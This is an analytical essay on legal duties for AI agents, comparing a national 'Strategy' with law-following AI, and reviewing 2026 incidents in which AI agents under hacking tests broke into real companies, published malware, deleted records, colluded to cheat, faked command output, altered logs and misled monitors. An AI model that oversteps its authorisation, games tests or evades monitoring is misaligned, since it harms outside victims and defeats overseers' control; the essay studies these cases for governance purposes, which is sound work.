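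Even a very safe agent may sell badly if buyers can't tell that it is safe. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on the average car. Owners of good cars then withdraw them because the price is too low, which lowers the average quality and so the price. In the worst case, this repeats until only bad cars are left or the market disappears.

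The same could happen to the $3,000 safeguard. It saves the chain $7,500 a year, so the chain would pay $5,000 for it, and the developer would make $2,000. But if the chain can't tell whether an agent has the safeguard, it won't pay extra for one that is said to have it, and a developer can save $3,000 by leaving it out. The market then ends up without a safeguard that every buyer wants and that is worth more than twice its cost.

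A general duty of care may not do much to help buyers tell good agents from bad, because good and bad developers will all say they comply. Buyers need information about particular agents. Akerlof mentioned guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies for ordinary goods, and the Strategy's reputation records would serve a similar purpose for agents. Insurance premiums might also help, since an insurer that charges $8,000 to cover one agent and $16,000 to cover another has shown buyers which one it considers riskier. Liability helps indirectly, by making it expensive for developers to promise safeguards that don't exist.

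The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence* develops the trust argument more fully than the Strategy does, relying mainly on this kind of information. It argues that independent testing, incident reports and authentication standards reduce uncertainty and build trust, which lets AI spread. Safer agents sold abroad also help foreign buyers, so the argument must explain why one country might benefit more than others. The paper argues that the first country with trusted standards could set them for the rest of the world, charge more for its products and supply the infrastructure its allies depend on.

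The Council's cautionary example fits the argument less well. In January 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email, calendars and messages, spread quickly among users who gave it full access to their systems, including their private files. The Council presents this as an example of AI without governance. But these users trusted an agent without waiting for a legal framework, so distrust can't be what holds everyone back. The argument is more plausible for hospitals and banks, which have more to lose and could face lawsuits from many more people.

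## How does the proposal relate to law-following AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues want agents to stay within the law partly so that people will use more of them. Some legal scholars want much the same thing because they fear what a government or a criminal could do with agents that carry out any order. Their proposal, law-following AI, is that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. Cullen O'Keefe, now at the Institute for Law & AI, first sketched the idea in a series of forum posts in 2022, and O'Keefe and colleagues developed it in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. The Fordham article cites the Strategy and thanks Hendrycks, among others, for comments.

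### Loyal, but only within the law

Suppose a haulage company uses an agent to schedule its lorries. The law limits how long a driver may drive, and an electronic log records the hours. One evening a customer demands a delivery by six in the morning, but the only available driver has reached his limit. The manager tells the agent to get the load there anyway.

A law-following agent would refuse to send the driver, tell the manager so, and look for a lawful alternative, such as hiring a driver from another company. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but treats the law only as a source of risk to its principal. The henchman would estimate the chance of an inspection and the size of the fine. If the delivery was worth more than the expected fine, it would send the driver and alter the log.

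Henchmen would still obey the law much of the time, because breaking it often isn't worth the risk. O'Keefe and colleagues compare them to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit. This is why they don't think liability is enough by itself. Liability deters a henchman only if someone is likely to notice the offence, trace it and win in court, and an agent that can alter the log can make all of that less likely. A henchman could also be a better accomplice than a person. A plea bargain wouldn't tempt it, its owner could erase its memory, and it might hide a crime even from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

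Some buyers will want AI henchmen, meaning agents that break the law to serve their principals. O'Keefe and colleagues describe every law-following constraint as a tax on the principal's goals, since each refusal leaves the principal worse off in some way. This complicates the argument that legal duties build trust and so speed up adoption. Other road users would trust a haulage company's scheduling agent more if it followed the law, and the company's insurer might too, but the company chooses the agent and may prefer one that breaks the law to deliver on time. A legal requirement could still help honest companies by preventing domestic rivals from using henchmen to undercut them.

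The idea that law comes before orders is old. Human agents have a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and they remain liable for wrongs their principals told them to commit. The law shapes companies and governments in advance as well as punishing them afterwards. People may set up companies only for lawful purposes, directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their duty to it, and soldiers must refuse some unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues want to treat AI agents in the same way.

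O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan don't insist that agents obey every law perfectly. They give priority to constitutional law and the central parts of criminal and tort law, and they allow that an agent might sometimes do something that could turn out to be illegal. They are also unsure whether private companies should have to use law-following agents, and they take a firm position only on the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. The haulage company might therefore remain free to use a henchman, though it would risk lawsuits and fines.

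Earlier scholars mostly doubted that software could follow the law as a whole, because they assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. Current AI models can read statutes in ordinary language, so the scheduling agent could look up the rules on driving hours itself and consult a lawyer in hard cases, but it might still not obey the rules.

### Duties without personhood

The rules on driving hours bind the driver and the company but not the scheduling software, which isn't a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents such as this software "legal actors", with duties but no rights. The law would have to treat what an agent does as the agent's own action and impose duties on it.

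Proponents of law-following AI answer the objection that software is only a tool by arguing that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They also think it would be unjust to let a company reduce the duties owed to the public by replacing a person with software. A human scheduler who altered the log would have broken the law himself, even if his manager had told him to do it.

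A less ambitious option is to say that an AI agent has broken the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe, writing for LawAI, calls this the "fictive" approach. It needs no new legal status and resembles how people talk about rulers with immunity. For example, we can discuss whether the King of England acted lawfully even if no court could try him.

O'Keefe nevertheless prefers actual duties, partly because agents may eventually do things no human could. Suppose the scheduling agent makes 300 copies of itself, has each negotiate with a different driver, and then erases what the copies learned. A jury would struggle to imagine a person doing this, let alone decide what that person knew. The fictive approach also fails for laws written only for AI, since no human could break them.

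The second problem affects the Strategy directly. People may legally tell most lies, so a court couldn't enforce the Strategy's ban on known falsehoods by asking whether a human would have broken the law. A legislature would have to impose a duty not to lie on the agent itself, or require developers and deployers to make sure that their agents don't lie. Putting the duty on developers and deployers would need no new legal status for agents, and it fits better with the position of Hendrycks and colleagues, who refuse to hold agents directly accountable.

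There may be another reason to avoid giving agents actual duties. O'Keefe points out that once the law recognises agents as bearers of duties, it can more easily grant them rights later. He considers this an advantage because it keeps the option open, but people worried about humans gradually losing control are more likely to see it as a drawback.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that the new status is the easiest part of the proposal to put into practice, because similar arrangements already exist. Spanish law recognises "entities without legal personality", such as investment funds and the communities of owners that run blocks of flats. These entities have their own tax numbers, can hold separate assets, and can be sued and fined in their own names. British authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, also hold separate assets and need a regulator's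 approval to operate. By analogy, an AI agent could have a fund for paying damages, and a regulator could withdraw the agent's permission to run.

These examples are good evidence that a victim could collect money from something that isn't a legal person, but weaker evidence that it makes sense to impose duties of conduct on software. An investment fund's managers, not the fund itself, read the law and decide whether to obey it, and the law can punish them.

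More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. In the proceedings, published in May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues record objections to the new status. Some participants worried that it would draw attention away from developers. Others thought that duties without rights would be unworkable, since an agent accused of breaking the law might need a lawyer, a right of appeal and the defences available to a human defendant.

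According to the proceedings, agents would need some rights of this kind, though many fewer than people have. This is a real concession, because the idea appealed to opponents of AI personhood mainly as a status without rights. The problem is smaller if only the company faces the consequences, because it already has the right to defend itself in court.

### Judging an agent's state of mind

Altering a driver's log might be a crime only if the person altering it knew the new entry was false. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to decide whether an agent "knew". A court could infer knowledge from the information the agent received, so an agent given the driver's true hours would count as knowing them. The court could also read the agent's written reasoning, though this doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. Researchers may eventually be able to tell from a model's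 internal workings whether it foresaw a result. A jury could weigh all this evidence together, much as some scholars propose for companies, which also lack minds.

In a poll, participants at the workshop split evenly on whether a person's intention is a real inner state that a court tries to discover or whatever best explains the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred some version of the second view. That view is easier to apply in court because nobody has to settle whether software has experiences.

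O'Keefe and colleagues also consider dropping the state-of-mind requirement. They imagine a separate offence for agents, "deceptive business practice*", which an agent would commit by making a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. They cite the Strategy here because Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same approach. O'Keefe and colleagues treat it as one option among several and leave the choice to further research.

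### Agents with government power

The case for law-following AI is strongest when a government uses the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who needs daily medicine for a month to protect his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf, even where the prisoner can't sue the state itself.

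If an AI warden does the same thing, the prisoner gets nothing, only because software has replaced an official. He can't sue the AI warden, because it isn't a person. He has no claim against the medical staff, because the forged note deceived them too. The state still has its immunity, and it has nothing to pay on the AI warden's behalf, because the AI warden owes no damages.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress might fill this gap by letting victims sue the government for harm done by its agents. But money wouldn't restore the prisoner's sight. It might not change how officials behave either, because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the proceedings, damages are paid from public funds and not by the officials in charge. Few participants at the workshop disputed that liability would restrain AI agents in government less than it restrains human officials.

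AI agents that obey any order could also make it easier to seize power. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If such agents did most of this work, the leader would need far fewer willing people.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test how reliably agents follow the law and give sensitive work only to those that reach a minimum score. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make this requirement a condition of the funding that agencies use to buy and run agents.

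Their suggestions for the private sector are more tentative. Courts could treat the use of a henchman as negligence in itself, so that a victim would need to prove only that it caused the harm. Developers could be required to publish which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how well the agents follow them. If a henchman led someone into a bad contract, that person could have the right to cancel it. Chip makers could build hardware that runs only certified agents.

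Government agents could also refuse to deal with any agent whose identifier doesn't certify that it follows the law. The Strategy's identifiers would only link an agent to a person or company, so the haulage company's henchman could have a valid one.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection to their proposal may be that testing would slow the government's adoption of AI. They are optimistic that this can be avoided, but admit that the work remains to be done. They also expect foreign competitors to adopt agents without much hesitation, so the US government may feel it has little choice but to follow. Law-following design would then let it use agents in the military, the police and prisons with less danger of abuse. Competition between states is therefore also part of their argument, because it makes safeguards more urgent, but the safeguards are still meant to protect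 citizens.

### The two proposals compared

| | The Strategy | Law-following AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duties | Familiar legal concepts, such as reasonable care, adapted for agents | Existing law, starting with constitutional law and core criminal and tort law, plus new laws where needed |
| Letter or spirit of the law | Spirit | Undecided; an agent might predict how a court would rule |
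| Intent | Prevent the forbidden act, whatever the intent | Infer intent from instructions, reasoning and behaviour, or judge the act alone |
| Lying | No known falsehoods, even where a human could legally lie | Forbidden only where the law forbids it |
| Loyalty to the principal | A duty in its own right, with a duty to keep the principal informed | Assumed as part of the design, with the law as its limit |
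| Enforcement | Identifiers, insurance, reputation records, filters and human review | Tests before use in government; liability and lighter rules elsewhere |
| Where the case is strongest | Private agents that deal with strangers | Agents that hold government power |
| Stated purpose | Economic strength and national security | Life, liberty and the rule of law |

The row on lying matters most in everyday business. If the manager tells the agent to assure a customer that the lorry has left when it hasn't, the lie may well be legal. An agent under the Strategy's duties would refuse, but a law-following agent might tell the lie unless the developer had separately trained it to be honest.

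For government, however, O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal covers more than the Strategy does. They want an agent to obey the constitutional limits on searches even if a police chief orders it to search someone's files without a warrant. The Strategy's duty of care might stop the search if hacking into the files would be a crime, but the Strategy doesn't list constitutional limits on the state.

The difference in purpose matters when safety and speed conflict. Suppose testing whether an agent follows the law would delay a useful military system by six months. Someone who supports the tests to strengthen the country should drop them if the delay weakens it more than the tests strengthen it, while someone who supports them to uphold the rule of law could accept that loss.

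### Loyalty, vague laws and borders

An agent that may refuse illegal orders is not completely loyal. The usual reply is that human agents have never owed their principals illegal acts, so the principal loses nothing he was entitled to. This works when the agent knows the facts. But if a driver's log shows too little rest and the manager says the log is wrong, the agent may not be able to tell whether the order is legal. An agent that refuses whenever it has a doubt will be nearly useless, while one that accepts any explanation will help a dishonest manager almost as much as one that knowingly breaks the law. Developers already have to balance these errors when they decide which requests a chatbot should refuse.

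Some scholars would rely more on loyalty. Workshop participants overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the traditional tests for imposing fiduciary duties, which supports the Strategy's duty of loyalty. One suggestion was to have agents owe such duties to many parties at once, perhaps including the general public, and balance them against each other. This might capture more of what matters than a rule against breaking the law, but it would also give the agent much more discretion, and an agent with that discretion can more easily justify doing what its principal wants.

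The law is often vague as well. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might act on its best prediction of how a court would rule, which would tie it to an authority that people already accept. The prediction would need limits, since an agent shouldn't conclude that an act is legal because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or get its principal a pardon. Many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on.

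Vagueness is especially dangerous in war. Under international humanitarian law, whether an attack is lawful can depend on weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and there is no formula for doing so. An autonomous weapon that is too permissive will kill civilians unlawfully, while one that is too cautious may refuse to fire at a lawful target and leave friendly soldiers exposed. The Strategy favors more AI in the armed forces, so it has to address this problem.

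Hernandez Delgado raises a more general difficulty. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, such as a category in the log that technically allows the driver to keep going. To follow the spirit instead, it has to work out what the rule is for, which requires judgements about values. But avoiding disputes about values was one of the main reasons for using law.

The objection is a bigger problem for the Strategy, which commits to the spirit of the law, than for O'Keefe and colleagues, who leave the matter open. But it doesn't defeat either proposal. Judges have long disagreed about the purposes of laws, and the legal system, unlike ethics, has a way to settle those disagreements.

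Relying on courts creates a new problem, because a single judge's mistaken reading of the law could change how every law-following agent in the country behaves. The damage could be much greater than when people apply the ruling one at a time. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Hernandez Delgado points out that laws also conflict across borders. If one country allows eleven hours at the wheel and its neighbour allows thirteen, the agent can comply with both by keeping to eleven. But if one country's court orders the company to hand over its drivers' records and another country's privacy law forbids it, the agent can't obey both. A prison agent will seldom face this problem, because it works for one government in one place. The Strategy's agents would face it much more often, because they would trade with strangers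 online, so the Strategy has a greater need for a rule to decide whose law applies.

### Unjust laws and empty duties

Some laws are unjust, and an agent that always obeyed them would serve the public badly. O'Keefe and colleagues respond mainly by comparing law with the alternative, in which AI companies choose the values themselves. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google tried to make its pictures more varied. Many people saw this as Google imposing its politics on users. Laws at least come from elected legislatures, and independent courts can review them.

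This argument depends on having such legislatures and courts. In a dictatorship, an agent that follows the law could help imprison the government's critics. Even in a democracy, people don't usually want every law enforced perfectly. Legislators write broad rules expecting officials to overlook minor breaches, and some disobedience helps to change bad laws. The workshop proceedings mention research on what would happen if software monitored every website for compliance with European data protection law. Rules that authorities now rarely enforce could then have effects legislators never intended.

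O'Keefe and colleagues can reduce the problem by requiring agents to obey only the most important laws. They also accept constraints besides the law, so a developer could train an agent to refuse acts that are legal but cruel. This helps when the law merely permits something wrong, but if the law requires it, the developer has to decide which constraint takes priority, and that reopens the argument about whose values the agent should follow.

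Another worry is that a duty means little if the agent can't suffer for breaching it. O'Keefe and colleagues mostly agree that punishing an agent is pointless, so they want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law, with penalties for people who build or use agents that don't. Hernandez Delgado's proposal would add a separate fund to compensate victims and a revocable licence so that a dangerous agent could be stopped. Neither would give the agent a reason to obey unless it cared about losing its money or its permission to run.

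The proposal then depends on whether developers can build agents that reliably follow the law. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during testing but stops when it believes nobody is watching. The law may be a more legitimate standard than a company's own values, but that doesn't make it easier to train an agent to follow it. Hernandez Delgado therefore recommends monitoring agents after deployment and retesting them whenever they gain new abilities. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that current methods offer no strong guarantee of compliance, and consider this a reason for more research on aligning agents with the law.

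### Does either proposal need the other?

The Strategy needs law-following design, at least for the agents that governments use. Its identifiers and insurance are meant for a market in which victims can sue and careless companies pay more. They do much less to restrain an army or a prison service, which may be immune from lawsuits and has no competitors. But Hendrycks and colleagues want the military to adopt AI quickly. Without agents that refuse illegal orders, a state that followed their advice could become more powerful abroad and also more dangerous to its own citizens.

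The Strategy doesn't need to treat AI agents as legal actors. Legislatures could require companies and agencies to build and use agents that meet certain standards, and punish companies and officials that don't comply. This would fit the Strategy's refusal to give agents rights and avoid the question of what a fair trial for software would involve.

The argument for law-following AI doesn't depend on the Strategy's claim about competitiveness. The prisoner's case against the AI warden would be just as strong if the country had no rivals. Proponents of law-following AI could still adopt the Strategy's duties of honesty and loyalty for private agents, the area where O'Keefe and colleagues' views are least settled.

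## Can today's AI agents be relied on to obey the law?

The Strategy and law-following AI both depend on agents that follow the rules even when breaking them would help finish the job. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google admitted that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. A person who did this knowingly would usually be committing a crime.

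Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic found four in a search of about 481 million records, mostly from testing and training. But they are unusually good evidence of what agents do when a rule conflicts with their goal, because investigators could read the agents' written reasoning and, in some cases, rerun the events.

### The intrusions of 2026

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. In a common exercise, the model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. It runs without its normal safeguards against hacking, and it should have no internet access.

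The exercises at Anthropic, Google and Meta had a route to the internet because of configuration errors in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and that the model stopped once it identified the systems as real. Meta's Muse Spark broke into one company, according to Gold's CNN report, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta confirmed this in August and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

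Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents involving its Claude models. It later found a fourth, from January. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

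Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models, by contrast, got out by themselves. In July, models taking a very hard hacking test got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

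Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own models. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how much this mattered.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took increasing risks. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against reaching the solution. Another paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real systems, and an agent with no authority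 over it replied "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A duty of loyalty to the principal doesn't help much if an agent will take orders from anyone who posts on a message board.

### What did the models know?

If a person had done what Claude did, their guilt would depend heavily on what they knew. The test instructions stated that Claude had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it could attack. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

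By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In its new assessment, it identified two faults: "biased reasoning", in which the models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness", in which they continued the task even when this could cause harm.

Its investigators used much the same evidence that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest courts use, such as the model's written reasoning. They also went back to a point in the record, changed the evidence the model saw and ran it again from there, which no court can do with a human defendant.

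Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when there were stronger signs that the systems were real, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is close to legal recklessness, which requires awareness of a substantial risk. Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its conduct looks more like a careless mistake about permission.

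An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns, and Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck. This is a reason to be careful with Google's account of Gemini, since stopping three times doesn't establish that the model would reliably stop again. Google maintains that Gemini "acted appropriately" because it stopped, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which relays reports by The Verge and the Wall Street Journal.

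Anthropic also found, in its models' favour, that they stuck to their assigned task and never tried to hide what they had done. It considers such break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to hack and the normal safeguards are running. That is plausible for break-ins but less reassuring about other offences, which have occurred in tasks that did not call for a cyberattack. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing, a crime in the United States that it had earlier described as unethical. In a training task on a mock website, Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

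### Measuring compliance

There are few direct measurements of whether agents obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) mentions tests of whether agents trade on inside information, write deceptive marketing or infringe copyright, but gives no rates. It also notes that telling an agent to follow the relevant law sometimes helps. There are more figures on honesty, such as those from Ren and colleagues' test for lies, but many lies are legal.

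The most informative numbers come from Anthropic's attempt to recreate its worst incident in simulation. It gave models a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems. However, Mythos 5 had also stated that an environment was simulated when it was real.

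A second experiment measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, such as one that tempted the model to attack computers outside the permitted network. Each model ran every scenario five times, and another AI model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 had median scores of about 5 to 7. Mythos 5 had a median of 4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had medians of 1, though a few of their runs scored much worse.

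This is real progress, but the median is the wrong measure of legal compliance, because an agent that typically obeys the law may still sometimes break it.

Anthropic also looked for milder cases in training, where a model recognised a constraint but found a rationale for violating it. A classifier flagged about 2% of Mythos 5's episodes late in training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the most common type, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. The constraints were mostly task instructions rather than laws, but the AI henchman described by O'Keefe and colleagues reasons about the law in the same way.

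### What training can achieve

No developer can train an agent on every law, so its reliability depends on whether good behaviour carries over from the training cases to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that it sometimes does. When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

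When they instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved, but its results in separate audits didn't. A developer could therefore train an agent to pass an official compliance test without making it any more law-abiding elsewhere.

Teaching reasons fits an old distinction in legal philosophy that Kolt applies to AI. Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about the penalties. H. L. A. Hart replied, in effect, that people in a working legal system also use the law as a standard for judging their own conduct. An agent that used the law this way would obey even when nobody was watching and might respect the spirit of a rule as well as its letter. Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build such an agent.

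Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was gloomier about training in general. He wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found a kind of training that didn't carry over. Lindsey was giving a broad judgement, not reporting an experiment, but he was writing from inside the company that produced the encouraging results.

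Some of Anthropic's alignment training tasks are impossible to complete legitimately, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. In the investigation of Mythos 5, researchers took a version from midway through training, with a median score of 6 for biased reasoning, and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. Its median score fell to 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5. It built one model with them and one without, and released the one without. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Employees found the model built without them much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake.

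That history counts against the claim that trustworthy agents will win customers. A developer that takes safety seriously expected its users to prefer the less careful model, and its tests didn't reveal how much less careful the model was. The history also strengthens the case for a legal duty that binds every developer.

### Why passing a test proves little

An agent that breaks rules 5% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing 60 compliance tests in a row, because 0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.05. At that rate, the restaurant chain's ordering agent would commit 500 violations a year across its 10,000 orders. A tester would need about 30,000 clean results to rule out a violation rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

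Running 30,000 tests is feasible with software, but making them resemble real use is much harder. Although Anthropic tested Mythos 5 extensively before releasing it, it had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may do this more than the company believes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models sabotage safety research when they work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and whether they can tell such a test from real use. Without the second measurement, a good result on the first is hard to interpret.

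Mythos 5 had the opposite problem. It treated the real internet as a test. Anthropic suspects that models tend to assume this because so much of their training takes place in simulations. More simulated testing won't fix this problem if the models learn that harm in a simulation is acceptable.

A reassuring conclusion about AI risk can establish little, as an outside review of Anthropic's risk report shows. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident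 that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples omitted from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An agent that does no harm because it lacks the ability is not following a rule, and that inability is no reassurance once a more capable model replaces it. The review also concerned catastrophes, and a model far too weak to cause one could still falsify a driver's log.

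### Three difficulties with more capable agents

Kolt expects legal compliance to become harder to ensure as agents become more capable than people. Current methods may not work on such agents, because a very capable agent could avoid obvious violations while committing others that people can't detect. One remedy is to have AI systems check other AI systems, but this can fail. In the Mythos 5 case, one of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

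Human law may also be the wrong standard for AI agents. It relies on ideas such as the reasonable person and the guilty mind, and it assumes that actors are only as fast and as numerous as humans. Billions of agents could each make small, lawful decisions that together do serious damage. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI that has all the world's financial data and laws and the goal of maximizing profit legally. It might find loopholes that nobody else could understand. Kolt acknowledges that corporations and governments have posed similar problems for centuries, but he doesn't think the law has handled those especially well.

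The last difficulty is that AI agents will help to write and enforce the law that governs them. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts lenient rules on cryptocurrency so that agents can trade more freely. This is speculative, but Claude models have already written first drafts of parts of Claude's constitution. If agents shape the law, an agent's obedience to it protects people less. Some scholars would respond by making agents full legal actors with rights. Kolt worries that this could give agents more power to shape the law against human interests.

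### What could a regulator verify now?

A regulator can't currently verify that an agent obeys the law, though it could verify several narrower things. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them, because there is no settled way to measure whether a system would undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to check.

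It could check whether a test environment has a route to the internet. Such a check would probably have prevented the incidents at Google and Meta and the four that Anthropic assessed, though perhaps not the one at OpenAI, where the models found their own way out of the test environment. In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal containment requirements, testing standards and disclosure duties.

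It could also check whether companies report incidents, provided the duty to report depends on what the agent did. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the companies in late July, but Google confirmed the Gemini incidents only in September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google explained that it didn't consider them misalignment. Anthropic revised its first judgement of its own models' motives after about six weeks. A duty to report every unauthorised entry into an outsider's system wouldn't require such judgements, much as the Strategy focuses on the act rather than the intent.

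Monitoring systems can be tested too. Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, so a regulator could ask other developers to run their monitors on it. Anthropic ran this test on the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's actions, which looked like a normal exercise.

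All of this depends on accurate records. Some of the agents in the OpenAI case altered activity logs that they could reach. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, agents had faked the output of a command. The investigators found no successful changes to the original transcripts, and the fakes they saw were obvious trial runs. A regulator should still confirm that an agent can't edit the records used to judge it.

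Outside investigators can check more if they have good access and can publish freely. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review but didn't. By November the terms had improved. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. A regulator could require such terms.

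Finally, anyone can read the instructions that developers publish for their models. Kolt notes that the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution doesn't include obeying the law among its absolute constraints. A legislature could require developers to add it and could confirm within minutes that they had, but checking whether the model followed it would involve all the problems of testing.

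## Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm?

Nobody can yet verify in advance that an AI agent will obey the law, so it matters who pays when one doesn't. American law often doesn't make clear who is liable, and the victim may sometimes bear the whole loss.

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to find cheap hotel rooms for its clients. A software firm built the agent on a large developer's model and sells it to travel companies. One small hotel's website blocks automated searches, so the agent guesses the administrator's password, which is still the factory default, and logs in to read the room rates. In the process it corrupts the booking database, which costs the hotel $80,000. Nobody at the travel agency, the software firm or the developer told the agent to break in or knew that it had.

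An AI agent may already have caused minor harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else to make room for him.

### The hotel looks for someone to sue

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking statute, imposes liability for getting into a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has, as PYMNTS explains. If a clerk at the travel agency had guessed the password, the hotel would have a strong case. But the access must be intentional, even for the offences that cover accidental damage, and no human intended it here. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* makes the same point about Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI meant to attack. The hotel could sue for compensation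 under the statute, but it would face the same requirement.

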